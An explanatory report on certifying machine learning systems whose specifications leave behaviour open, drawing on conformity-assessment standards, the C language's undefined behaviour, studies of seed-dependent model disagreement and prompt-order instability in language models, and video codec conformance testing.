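# Certifying machine learning systems against specifications that do not fully determine their behaviour

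## What it means to certify a system against a specification

Certification is a third party's written statement that a particular object meets specified requirements. Household appliances, radio transmitters, food factories and some food factory workers are certified. Usually one party writes the requirements, another builds something to meet them, and an independent body examines the result and signs a certificate. Machine learning systems, which acquire their behaviour by training on examples, fit this process badly because a written specification nearly always allows many different systems, and training produces one of them. A certifier therefore has to be clear whether the certificate covers that particular system, the specification, or the way the makers work.

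Most of the vocabulary is older than the problem. It comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The core of this vocabulary grew out of the certification of ordinary manufactured goods.

### A specification as a rule about outputs

A specification is a document stating requirements. *Specification*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) that reproduces ISO's definition, includes technical drawings and work instructions among its examples. An implementation is anything built to meet the specification, such as a pipe, a chip or a program. Conformance means that the specification permits everything the implementation does. ISO now deprecates the term "conformance" in favour of "conformity", according to ERA's *Conformity*,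 but software testers still use "conformance".

Certification checks a system only against stated requirements. The final draft for the 2026 edition of ISO's *Quality management* (2015) defines a requirement broadly, as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". For conformity assessment, ISO/IEC use a narrower term, "specified requirement", meaning a need or expectation that somebody has stated. A buyer of dictation software may assume that the program will not make up sentences during a silence, but an assessor cannot check the program against that expectation if nobody wrote it down.

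The people who write a specification partly choose how much it leaves open. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and manufacturers may use any material and shape that passes. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel. The primer recommends performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. A specification that many different products satisfy is therefore not necessarily a bad one.

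The idea is easier to handle in symbols. Let *X* be the set of inputs in scope, and let *S* be a rule that assigns to each input *x* a set *S(x)* of permitted outputs. An implementation *f* conforms to the specification if

*f(x)* ∈ *S(x)* for every *x* in *X*.

If *f* can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, every output it might give must lie in *S(x)*. The specification is fully determining when every *S(x)* has exactly one member. All conforming systems then agree on every input in scope, and a reader can work out from the specification alone what they will do. If any *S(x)* has more than one member, the specification is underdetermined, because two conforming systems can differ at that input. The number of conforming deterministic systems is the product of the sizes of the sets, so ten inputs with two permitted outputs each admit 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. If some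 *S(x)* is empty, the requirements contradict one another at that input and no system can conform.

Examples of the two cases are a video decoder, which turns a compressed stream back into pictures, and a speech recogniser, which turns a recording into text.

| | Video decoder | Speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Input *x* | A valid compressed stream | A recording of someone saying "I'll be there at ten thirty" |
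| Permitted outputs *S(x)* | The sequence of pictures that the standard's decoding procedure yields | "I'll be there at ten thirty", "I will be there at 10:30", and any other transcript that a careful listener would accept |
| Members of *S(x)* | One | Many |
| Two conforming systems given the same input | Identical pictures | Possibly different text |

The decoder is a fixed-function system because its standard sets the correct output for every valid input, exactly or within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of ε, *S(x)* contains more than one output, but they all lie in a narrow band around one reference output, so any two differ by at most 2ε. Codec standards can supply test streams with reference outputs to check against. The recogniser's acceptable outputs do not cluster around one reference in this way. "10:30" and "ten thirty" have no character in common, and a court and a subtitling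 company might well prefer different ones.

Some requirements cannot be stated input by input. "At most five words wrong in a hundred, over a stated population of recordings" is a condition on *f* as a whole, and it does not rule out any single transcript, however bad. To cover such requirements, a specification has to be treated as a set of permitted systems. Specifications given by a rule *S(x)* are a special case.

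### What a conformance test can show

Conformance testing means running the implementation on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with what the specification permits. A conformance test suite is the finite set of inputs and pass criteria that testers use. *Conformance Testing*, another NIST guide, by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues, describes the typical suite as a collection of legal and illegal inputs with "expected results". A reference implementation, one that conforms by definition, can generate those results.

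Testing can refute conformance but cannot establish it. One input *x* with *f(x)* outside *S(x)* shows that the implementation does not conform. A clean pass on a test set *T* shows only that *f(x)* lies in *S(x)* for the members of *T*, and *T* is nearly always a tiny part of *X*. In an example from NIST's *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999), a page with thirteen fields, each accepting three possible inputs, requires 3¹³, or 1,594,323, test cases. POSIX.1, a standard for operating-system interfaces, has about 37 error conditions, according to the same overview. Because one error can mask another, an exhaustive test would have to try all 2³⁷ combinations, more than 137 billion. Gray and colleagues call the practical alternative falsification testing, and claim only that finding no errors justifies more confidence when the set of inputs is larger and more varied.

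NIST's *Conformance Testing 101*, written for voting systems, also states that there can be no conformance test for behaviour the specification does not define. This limit matters more for learned systems. Where *S(x)* allows everything, every system passes, including systems that no customer would want.

### Who tests, who certifies, who accredits

Conformity assessment is the general name for all this checking. ISO/IEC define it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It includes testing, inspection (examining an object, often with professional judgement) and auditing (reviewing records and other evidence), as well as the decision and statement that follow.

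Who does the checking matters as much as the method, and the standard classifies checkers by their interest in the object. The first party is the maker or provider. The second party is a customer or anyone else with a user's interest. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A chart in StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* shows that manufacturers, buyers and independent laboratories can all test, but manufacturers and buyers cannot certify.

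The written statement at the end is an attestation. It is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if an independent body does. ISO/IEC note that there is no corresponding term for a customer's attestation. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a maker's declaration is generally suitable where nonconformity would do little harm, or where the authorities can impose penalties for bad products and remove them from the market. ISO does not issue certificates itself, and its web page *Conformity assessment* directs applicants to external certification bodies.

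Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a testing laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. It covers the body, not the products the body assesses. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations on assessing AI, arranges the structure of assessment in five levels, with the requirements on accreditation bodies at level 1 and the product, process, service, system or person under assessment at level 5.

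Certification can continue after the certificate is issued. In the United States, private certification bodies approved by the Federal Communications Commission certify radio transmitters. The Commission requires these bodies to keep checking samples taken from suppliers or the market. This repeated checking is called surveillance.

A certificate also covers less than people tend to assume. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to be sure that a coffee pot is electrically safe. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, even an honest certificate against it does not show that the pot is safe. Under some schemes, a certified product may have known errors. Gray and colleagues mention schemes in which the certificate states only that testing was completed and lists the errors, and a hybrid in which an error-free product might get a two-year certificate and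 a product with errors a one-year certificate. ISO/IEC add that an attestation is not by itself a legal guarantee.

### How a trained model comes about

An engineer who doubts a decoder's test results can compare its source code with the standard's procedure step by step. Engineers usually cannot do this with a trained model, because its rules are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe learning rules from data as induction and writing them by hand as deduction.

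Take the speech recogniser again. Its developers begin with a large formula *f_w* that turns a recording into text and contains a great many adjustable numbers *w*, the weights. They collect data, here recordings *x₁, …, xₙ* with transcripts *y₁, …, yₙ* that people have typed. They choose an objective, which is a measure *L* of how far the system's output lies from the typed transcript. Training is a search for weights that make the average

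(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f_w(xᵢ)*, *yᵢ*)

small. The training program fills *w* with random numbers, takes a handful of recordings, calculates how the error on them would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next handful. After enough rounds the developers stop it and keep the weights. The random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, settles the starting weights and usually the order of the recordings as well. A different seed generally leads to different final weights, and so to a system that may do just as well on average and still transcribe some recordings differently.

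The developers write the formula, the objective and the training program, but no one writes a rule that "ten thirty" should come out as "10:30". The mapping from sound to text exists only as numbers in the weights. The trained artefact, meaning the weights and the code that runs them, is one of many that the same data and objective could have produced. The objective cannot replace the specification, because it rewards a low average over *n* recordings, whereas *S* concerns every recording in scope, nearly all of which the developers have never heard.

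Tambon and colleagues conclude that the specification of a machine learning system must cover the data and the learning process as well as the code, and that most earlier software standards therefore do not apply. They wrote in 2021 that no method existed for certifying machine learning software, in the sense of a third party giving written assurance. That finding about methods is dated, but the reason they give for it, that the software's rules come from data, still applies.

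### What a certificate can be about

If the code alone no longer determines the system's behaviour, a certifier has to decide what to examine. ISO/IEC define the object of conformity assessment broadly, as an "entity to which specified requirements apply". Their examples include products, processes, services, systems, data, designs, claims, persons and organisations. Four objects matter most for learned systems.

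The trained artefact is the closest thing to a product. It is comparable to a refrigerator with an ENERGY STAR label, an American energy-efficiency mark that requires third-party certification.

The list includes "design", as when an inspector approves building plans before construction begins. It doesn't mention specifications, but the definition is broad enough to cover them once somebody states requirements for them, for instance that no *S(x)* is empty.

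A process certificate concerns how something is made. To put an organic label on a bag of carrots, for example, the certifier looks into how the farmer grew them but does not measure what is in each carrot.

Most certificates issued to organisations cover their management systems, meaning how they run their connected parts to meet their aims. For example, a food factory can hold a certificate for food safety under ISO 22000. Auditors compare the factory's written policies and procedures with the standard and check that staff follow them, but they do not certify that any particular product is safe.

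People routinely reason from one of these objects to another, and in manufacturing they often have good grounds. CEN-CENELEC describe a European procedure in which an independent body may certify a specimen "representative of the production envisaged", after which checks on production, or on the factory's quality system, extend that finding to the goods on sale. The inference holds because the factory makes near-copies of the specimen. With medical software, people have reasoned from the process to the product. Assessors under Europe's former medical device directives expected makers to have their whole quality system assessed, because they held that software cannot be tested exhaustively and that only sound development, with monitoring after sale, could assure its safety.

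The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a scheme, the Overarching Properties, that separates some of these steps. As Tambon and colleagues summarise it, "intent" means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete relative to the behaviour people want, which is a property of the specification. "Correctness" means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions. "Acceptability" means that anything in the implementation beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. A speech recogniser that garbled drug names could have correctness without intent if its specification didn't mention them. Tambon and colleagues found the scheme hard to enforce because it lacked a clear checklist, and saw little sign of wide adoption by 2021.

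For learned systems, the open question is what a certificate for one object, such as a training process, lets its reader infer about another, such as a model that the process produces. Suppose an independent body certifies a developer's training process, and the developer runs it twice with different seeds, producing two models. The certificate covers how both were made, but a hospital that buys one of them for dictation wants to know what it will print when a doctor reads out a dose.

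## Ways a specification can leave behaviour open

Two hospital dictation models can write the same spoken dose differently and both conform to the specification. How much this should worry the hospital depends on why the specification allows the difference. Its writers may have considered both ways of writing a dose and accepted either, set only an average error rate, or never thought about doses at all. More than one system conforms in each case, so an assessor who knows only that a specification is underdetermined cannot tell whether this was intended.

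### How the C standard labels its gaps

The standard for the programming language C specifies what C code must do, but it deliberately leaves behaviour open in many places and identifies where it does so. *Question 11.33* of the comp.lang.c FAQ explains that this lets compilers, the programs that turn C code into machine instructions, generate efficient code and ignore marginal constructs that are hard to define.

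The standard has three main labels for such places. Behaviour is "unspecified" where the standard offers two or more possibilities and the compiler may take any of them, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. It is "implementation-defined" where the compiler also has a choice but its makers must document their choice. ISO's clause *implementation-defined behavior* (2005) gives the example of what happens to the highest bit when a program shifts a signed integer right. Behaviour is "undefined" where the standard imposes no requirements, so *S(x)* contains every possible outcome.

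Undefined behaviour is often intentional too. For example, the C standard does not define what happens when a program writes to position 42 of an array with five positions. *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft Svoboda prepared for the C committee, explains that defining any fixed outcome would force compilers to add a check to each array access, which would slow programs down. The standard leaves the check to programmers, who in effect promise never to write outside the array.

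Compilers take advantage of such promises. Programmers sometimes try to guard against overflow, where a number grows past the largest value the machine can store, by testing whether *x* + 1 is greater than *x*. For signed integers, that test can fail only if overflow happens. Because signed overflow is undefined, a compiler can delete the test and still conform to the specification, and many do. Svoboda adds that such bugs often do not appear at the settings developers use while debugging, so many tests can miss them.

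In C, any behaviour the standard does not define counts as undefined, even if the omission was accidental. The 1999 edition, for example, failed to address the remainder when a program divides the smallest signed integer by −1. The remainder is mathematically 0, but on a machine with 32-bit integers the quotient would be 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest value that fits. The 2011 edition made the case explicitly undefined, which informed programmers of the gap but still gave them no defined result.

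A written list of gaps can also be shortened. An annex to the current C standard, C23, lists 221 undefined behaviours. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) reports that by 23 August 2026 the committee had approved changes to the next version that remove 45 of them. But labels such as "implementation-defined" work only if readers agree on what they mean. Feather addressed *The meaning of "implementation-defined"* to the same committee because its members held "divergent views" on the term, even though the standard already defined it.

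### Six cases and how to tell them apart

A specification for a learned system can leave things open that C's labels do not cover. The table gives six cases, illustrated with invented clauses for dictation software.

| Case | Example clause | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate freedom | "Write times in words or in figures." | "ten thirty" or "10:30" |
| Numerical tolerance | "Time stamps shall lie within 50 milliseconds of the start of the word." | Any time stamp in a band 100 milliseconds wide |
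| Statistical requirement | "At most five words wrong in a hundred, over the stated population of recordings." | Which words are wrong |
| Vague or conflicting wording | "Transcribe every sound the speaker utters. Leave out hesitations." | Whether to print "um" |
| Silence about a need | No clause on recordings without speech | Anything, including invented sentences |
| Randomness at run time | "Each run may return any permitted transcript." | What the same program prints the second time |

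Deliberate freedom means that the specification's writers considered the alternatives and would accept any of them. With a tolerance, as in codec tests, the specification also gives a reference value and a permitted distance from it.

A tolerance differs from a statistical requirement in that one bad output is enough to break it. A time stamp that is 60 milliseconds off breaks the tolerance regardless of the program's other outputs, but one bad transcript may not break a limit on the average error rate. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* that correctness requirements for learned components must take this probabilistic form, because developers can neither fully specify how inputs relate to outcomes nor eliminate uncertainty about the outcomes. Their example is a component that detects stop signs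 correctly with a probability of 91%.

A statistical requirement leaves individual cases open, but whether a system meets it can still be definite. If two competent assessors have the correct answers and a complete record of what the system did on every recording in the population, they will agree on whether it met the limit. They may disagree about a clause such as "accurate enough for clinical use", because each may take it to permit a different set of systems. Conflicting clauses cause the same problem. Taken literally, the two clauses in the table permit no transcript for a speaker who says "um", so an assessor has to prioritise one, and a second assessor may choose the other. Behaviour specifications for language models also contain such conflicts. Svoboda mentions a paragraph in the C standard that arguably requires a data structure and its first member to have the same memory address,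 though the wording does not settle the question.

When a customer complains about a bad output, it can be hard to tell whether the specification is vague or silent about it. An assessor can find out by asking which clause the output might have broken. If the wording is vague, both sides can point to a clause and dispute its meaning. The specification is silent if, for example, the program invents a paragraph when transcribing a recording of an empty room and no clause or test population covers such recordings.

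Randomness at run time is a property of the implementation, not the specification, and it can occur together with any of the other cases. An assessor can detect it by running one installed system several times on the same input from the same starting state and checking whether the outputs vary. A difference that appears only between two separately trained models has some other cause.

Language models are often random by design. A model produces text in small pieces, calculating a probability for every candidate for the next piece. The surrounding program can take the most probable candidate or draw one at random according to these probabilities. If "10:30" has probability 0.6 and "ten thirty" has 0.4, two independent draws differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

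A language model can give different outputs for the same input even when random sampling is switched off. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) comes to 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, for instance because more users' requests share the machine. The effect on the probabilities is usually tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely candidates for the next token, and the rest of the text then depends on which one is chosen. An assessor who tests such a system once per input sees only one of the outputs that need checking.

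### What an error rate leaves open

Many requirements for learned systems are statistical. Suppose a specification requires a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to answer at least 95% of 1,000 yes/no cases correctly. Two classifiers that each make exactly 50 errors both just meet the requirement.

On a yes/no question two wrong answers are the same answer. The classifiers therefore disagree exactly where one is wrong and the other is right. If they have *k* errors in common, each has 50 − *k* errors of its own, and the number of disagreements is

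(50 − *k*) + (50 − *k*) = 100 − 2*k*.

An accuracy requirement leaves open which cases a classifier gets wrong. Two binary classifiers that each make 50 errors on the same 1,000 cases give identical answers if they share all their errors, but disagree on 100 cases if they share none. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to place 50 errors among 1,000 cases, and all of them meet the requirement equally well.

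Where a real pair falls in this range depends on how concentrated the errors are. If every case were equally hard and each classifier erred on a random 5% of them, the two would on average share 2.5 errors and disagree on 95 cases. If both classifiers got 900 easy cases right and each had an independent 50% chance of error on each of the other 100, each would again make about 50 errors, but they would disagree on about 50 cases. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as either of them errs, which would also put the pair near 50 disagreements.

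An assessor cannot tell from the score which cases the errors occur in. Jöckel and colleagues note that test reports for learned components commonly give the aggregate result without listing the cases that failed, since there is no separate fault behind each failure that a developer could find and repair. They also suggest requiring a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, that true accuracy is at least 95%. This makes the estimate of the error rate more trustworthy but does not limit which cases the errors occur in.

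### Fifty models from one training recipe

Machine learning developers often treated models with equal test scores as equivalent. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested this assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained fifty image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, using the same training data and program and changing only the random seed.

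The models scored almost equally well on the ordinary test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Two models one standard deviation below and above that average would score 17.3% and 22.1%, and their ordinary test scores would not predict which would do better.

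These models' individual answers differed more than their ordinary scores suggest. On average, a pair disagreed on 16.0% of the ImageNet test images. The models were wrong on about 24% of those images, so the rule Jordan cites is only approximate. On ObjectNet, a harder set of images showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs disagreed on 50.9%.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that developers kept out of training. The term applies to the pipeline rather than to a document. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces, which in this report's terms is silence about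 a need. Nothing in the pipeline required the models to cope with pixelated pictures, so their performance on such pictures depended partly on the seed.

The pixelation result has a weakness as evidence of harm, because all fifty models did badly. Their average loss of 56 points is far larger than the spread between them, so a buyer with pixelated pictures should reject them all. The medical tests in the same study are closer to a decision a buyer might face. In models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs, the seed made more difference on images from a new type of camera than the standard tests would have suggested. Models that recognise skin conditions were stable overall, but their accuracy for particular skin types varied with the seed.

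Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, 60,000 times with different random seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some runs went above 95%. When he split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%, so their advantage was mostly chance success on particular test pictures. He estimated that the variance in accuracy across runs was about twenty times smaller on the whole population of such pictures than on the test set.

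The seed still affected whether individual pictures were classified correctly. One test picture was classified correctly in 21,736 of the 60,000 runs, or 36.2%. Jordan also found that his conclusion fails when the test pictures come from a different distribution than the training pictures, which is the situation D'Amour and colleagues had examined. A training recipe can therefore determine the error rate quite closely on familiar kinds of input while leaving to chance which inputs the model gets wrong. On unfamiliar input, even the error rate can depend on the seed, which matters when certifying a training process.

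Even a small change to the seed can have this effect. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single bit of the starting weights. According to Jordan's summary, this led to as much disagreement between trained networks as all the other sources of randomness. Jordan replicated the result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Summers and Dinneen also varied training from 50 to 2,000 passes through the data, and performance varied between the resulting models by similar amounts across that range.

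### Equal scores and different answers

Models with similar accuracy can give different predictions for the same input, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. They call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Predictive multiplicity has drawn most attention where predictions affect people, such as in loan decisions or forecasts of reoffending. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. Models with higher capacity disagreed less, because they were more accurate.

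A similar effect can appear in language models without retraining. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) kept each model fixed and changed the form of the question. They tested sixteen models on eight question sets, including the medical multiple-choice questions of Med-HALT, where they shuffled the order of the options. Each model's answer was the option whose wording it gave the highest probability, so random sampling does not explain the changes in answers.

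An accuracy requirement may not distinguish between models that differ widely in how often their answers change between prompt variants. Llama2-13B-Chat, an openly available model from 2023, answered 34.84% of the Med-HALT questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 points between variants. Yet its answer changed in at least one variant on 60.54% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.55%, but changed its answer on only 31.03%. This measure is strict because a single deviating variant is enough to count a question, so adding variants can raise the percentage but not lower it. Both models are also small and old, and the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

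The requirement that an answer not depend on the order of the options also cannot be stated one input at a time. If a system needs this kind of stability, its specification must include it as a separate requirement.

A model can also give stable answers that are wrong. On one question in the study, about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, Llama3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish persistent errors from randomness because the two cause different harms and need different remedies. Measuring a model's uncertainty can reveal randomness, but a persistent error calls for better training data or a check against outside facts.

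Several groups have tried to reduce the disagreement between models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested an existing algorithm, Reconcile, which adjusted competing models until their predictions were almost identical. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin corrected training examples that no good model could predict, repaired biases near a given test case, and adjusted pairs of models that disagreed there. In their experiments, disagreement fell and accuracy remained competitive.

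Another approach is to leave some cases unstable and send them to a person. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) average the predictions of several equally good models. They refer a case to a human expert when the average is close to a tie or when the models' predictions shift under small changes to the input. They tested this on language-understanding tasks and on large language models adapted to classify rows of data. Compared with a single model, the method left fewer wrong predictions unchecked and gave experts only moderately more cases to review. It cannot catch every error because, as they point out, the models can all agree and still be wrong.

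### Whether openness is a defect

A good specification can leave a lot open, as a performance standard for water pipes does. Let *N(x)* be the set of outputs that the users can accept for input *x*. Openness at *x* is harmless if

*S(x)* ⊆ *N(x)*,

because then every permitted choice suits them, however many there are. It is harmful if *S(x)* contains an output outside *N(x)*, since a system may produce that output and still conform. With an error rate the comparison is between whole systems. A spam filter that misclassifies 50 messages in 1,000 may be acceptable whichever messages they are. If a classifier for skin disease makes 50 errors in 1,000 and nearly all of them fall on patients with dark skin, most hospitals would not accept it, although the overall rate is the same.

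Leaving behaviour open can also be useful. D'Amour and Heller observe that a pipeline might be able to return a model that meets every requirement people have in mind, though nothing guarantees that it will. If many models are equally accurate, a developer who discovers a missing requirement in time may be able to satisfy it without losing accuracy.

A specification contains *S* but not *N*. Suppose a doctor says "point five milligrams" and the specification lets a model transcribe this as either ".5 mg" or "0.5 mg". Both are fine in the subtitles of a hospital drama, but on a prescription, a nurse who overlooks the point in ".5 mg" reads a dose ten times too large. The users' needs differ between the two settings even though the clause and the model are the same. The specification's writers may have listed both forms on purpose, with subtitles in mind, so their intention does not establish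 that ".5 mg" is acceptable on a prescription.

Omissions are also hard to judge from the specification's text alone. A specification for a transcription program might omit both the typeface of the transcript and how to handle recordings without speech. Only someone who knows how people will use the program can tell that the second omission matters.

C's labels improve on this by telling programmers where the standard leaves behaviour open, but the warning helps only if programmers can act on it. A C programmer can check that an index into a five-element array lies between 0 and 4 before writing to it. The comparable boundary for a learned system is its application domain, the stated population of inputs and conditions for which it is certified. A doctor dictating to a speech recogniser in a noisy ward has no equally simple way to check whether the noise and her accent fall within that domain.

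D'Amour and Heller recommend testing specific requirements in addition to measuring the usual accuracy score, and designing those tests with people who know the setting where the model will be used. They expect developers to repeat this process because both the requirements and the world change. For the dictation software, that means asking the nurses how they read a dose before anyone decides that either spelling is acceptable.

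## How standards for codecs and other fixed-function systems test conformance

Conformance tests are most convincing for systems such as video decoders, where the standard defines the correct picture for every valid stream. The maker of a decoder doesn't need to ask anyone which output is correct, whereas a hospital has to ask its nurses which spellings of a dose are acceptable.

A codec is a pair of programs or chips, an encoder that compresses pictures or sound into a stream of bits and a decoder that turns the stream back into pictures or sound. H.264, H.265 and H.266 are successive video coding standards that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes jointly with ISO and IEC. According to Safari Books Online's *H.264 conformance, transport and licensing*, they exist so that one manufacturer's decoder can read the output of another manufacturer's encoder.

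Codec standards fix the format of the stream and what a decoder must do with it, but leave open how an encoder produces the stream. A film studio's encoder may search for hours for the shortest description of a scene, while a phone's encoder has only a fraction of a second. The two streams differ, but all conforming decoders produce the same pictures from a given stream.

For an encoder, the input *x* is a film, and *S(x)* is the set of all valid streams, whatever the film shows. The encoder's specification is therefore almost as underdetermined as a specification can be. Makers can accept this because codec standards specify the decoder exactly.

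### Testing a decoder

A maker first states which profile and level its decoder supports. A profile is a set of coding tools, and a level limits properties such as picture size and bit rate. Suzuki (2004), in *Draft Text of H.264/AVC Conformance Specification*, notes that once the maker has claimed a set of characteristics, the requirements are "fully determined" by H.264.

ISO/IEC's *Conformance testing for versatile video coding* (2022) gives the procedure for H.266. The claimed profile and level (and a "tier", which H.266 adds) determine a list of test streams. Each stream comes in a zipped file with a description, a log of the pictures the decoder should output, and a checksum of the decoded video. A checksum, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. It almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does, so a tester can check a long video without storing a second copy.

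The decoder under test then decodes every stream on the list, and the tester compares the results with those of the reference software decoder, a program published alongside the standard. For every stream, the two decoders must output the same pictures in the same order, and every sample, meaning the brightness or colour value at one point, must be identical. A decoder that passes may claim "output order conformance". To claim "output timing conformance" as well, it must deliver its pictures at the right moments while the bits arrive at the prescribed rate.

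The streams are chosen deliberately, and most test a particular coding tool. For example, H.266 can divide a picture's brightness and colour into blocks separately, and the stream CST_A contains every possible size of brightness block and colour block and every combination of the two. Another stream, DQ_A, tests a rounding method called dependent quantization. It first uses the tool with unrelated features switched off, then with two related features, and then switches between the tool and alternatives from picture to picture.

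A finished product can be hard to test. A television set, for example, usually has no socket from which a tester could read the decoded samples, and the picture on the screen has passed through a display process that the standard does not cover. In such cases ISO/IEC have the manufacturer run the comparison during design and development. The evidence then comes from the manufacturer itself, and it may concern an earlier version of the product on sale.

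### Testing an encoder

An encoder can claim conformance to H.264 under the current tests if the streams it generates conform (ITU-T, 2016). To check this, the tester runs the encoder on some films and gives each resulting stream to the reference decoder, which must read it without reporting an error.

Often, a second check compares hashes of decoded pictures. An encoder describes most pictures as changes to an earlier decoded picture, so it has to keep its own copy of what the decoder will produce. It can write a hash of that copy into the stream. If the reference decoder computes a different hash, the encoder has based its changes on pictures that no conforming decoder would produce.

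For H.266, ISO/IEC conclude that passing this test gives "only a strong presumption" that the stream meets the requirements, and only for the requirements that the reference decoder checks. A tester may need other tools to check, for instance, whether the stream would overfill a decoder's buffers. The conformance claim also covers every stream the encoder will ever write. Test authors cannot list these streams for someone else's encoder, although they can list the streams a decoder has to read.

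The test also does not check what the stream depicts. An encoder that turned every film into plain grey video would pass, because its streams would be valid and their hashes would match.

### How much rounding a decoder may do

Earlier video standards did not demand identical samples. They cut each picture into blocks of 8 × 8 values and described a block by 64 coefficients *F(u, v)*, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern. The decoder recovers the value *p(i, j)* at row *i* and column *j* with the inverse discrete cosine transform (IDCT):

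*p(i, j)* = ¼ Σᵤ Σᵥ *C(u) C(v) F(u, v)* cos((2*i* + 1)*u*π/16) cos((2*j* + 1)*v*π/16)

Here *u* and *v* run from 0 to 7, *C(0)* is 1/√2 and every other *C* is 1. Most of the cosines are irrational numbers, so a chip has to round them, and chips that round at different steps produce slightly different pictures. The standards therefore set limits on the error.

The limits go back to a proposal in AT&T Bell Laboratories' *Progress on Inverse DCT Accuracy Specifications* (1988), a bundle of letters between the laboratory's Barry Haskell and chip makers. In the proposed test, the tester generates 10,000 blocks of random values, transforms them into coefficients and rounds these to whole numbers. The tester then inverts the coefficients twice, once in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic as the reference and once on the chip. The tester does this for three ranges of values, and again with every sign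 reversed.

No value may be off by more than 1, so every squared error is either 0 or 1, and the other limits can be read as counts.

| Error | Limit | Meaning for one set of 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 1 | No value is off by more than one step |
| Mean square error at any of the 64 positions | 0.06 | At most 600 of the 10,000 values there are wrong |
| Mean square error overall | 0.02 | At most 12,800 of the 640,000 values are wrong |
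| Mean error at any position | 0.015 | Values too high and too low differ in number by at most 150 |
| Mean error overall | 0.0015 | Values too high and too low differ in number by at most 960 |

A block of zeros must also produce a block of zeros. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted these limits in its standard 1180-1990, published in March 1991 (IEEE, 1991).

The letters show how the participants arrived at the numbers. Toshiba simulated its designs and found that it needed at least 14 bits of internal precision for a straightforward version of the transform and 16 for a faster one. SGS-Thomson asked for the limit on the overall mean error to be loosened, because meeting it might take a lot of silicon. Haskell replied that picture quality was rather sensitive to this error. Hardware studies suggested that a mean error of 0.003 was acceptable, and he had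 split this equally between the encoder and the decoder. Within weeks SGS-Thomson had added bits to the numbers in its design and met every limit, and it said the extra hardware was negligible.

The mean error matters because errors accumulate. The encoder works out each change from its own copy of the previous picture. If the decoder rounds a value differently, the difference stays in the picture on which the decoder builds the next one. Leaving aside motion and clipping, the gap between the two copies after *n* predicted pictures is

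*eₙ* = *δ₁* + *δ₂* + … + *δₙ*,

where *δₖ* is the difference in rounding at picture *k*. Independent differences that are as often positive as negative partly cancel, and their sum typically grows with √*n*. A constant bias grows with *n*. Engineers call the growing gap drift.

IEEE 1180 also limited drift with a requirement on the encoder. An encoder had to send each area of the picture without reference to earlier pictures at least once in every 132 times that it predicted the area. If encoder and decoder were each biased by the permitted 0.015 at some position, in opposite directions, the gap there could reach 132 × 0.03 = 3.96 brightness steps out of 256. The IEEE withdrew the standard in 2003, while several video standards still referred to it. Sullivan (2005), in *Accuracy requirements standardization for 8x8 IDCT*, explained the need for a replacement, and ISO/IEC's *Accuracy requirements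 for implementation of integer-output 8x8 inverse discrete cosine transform* (2006) kept essentially the same limits. The new standard left out the 132-prediction rule, which applied to streams, because it covered only decoders.

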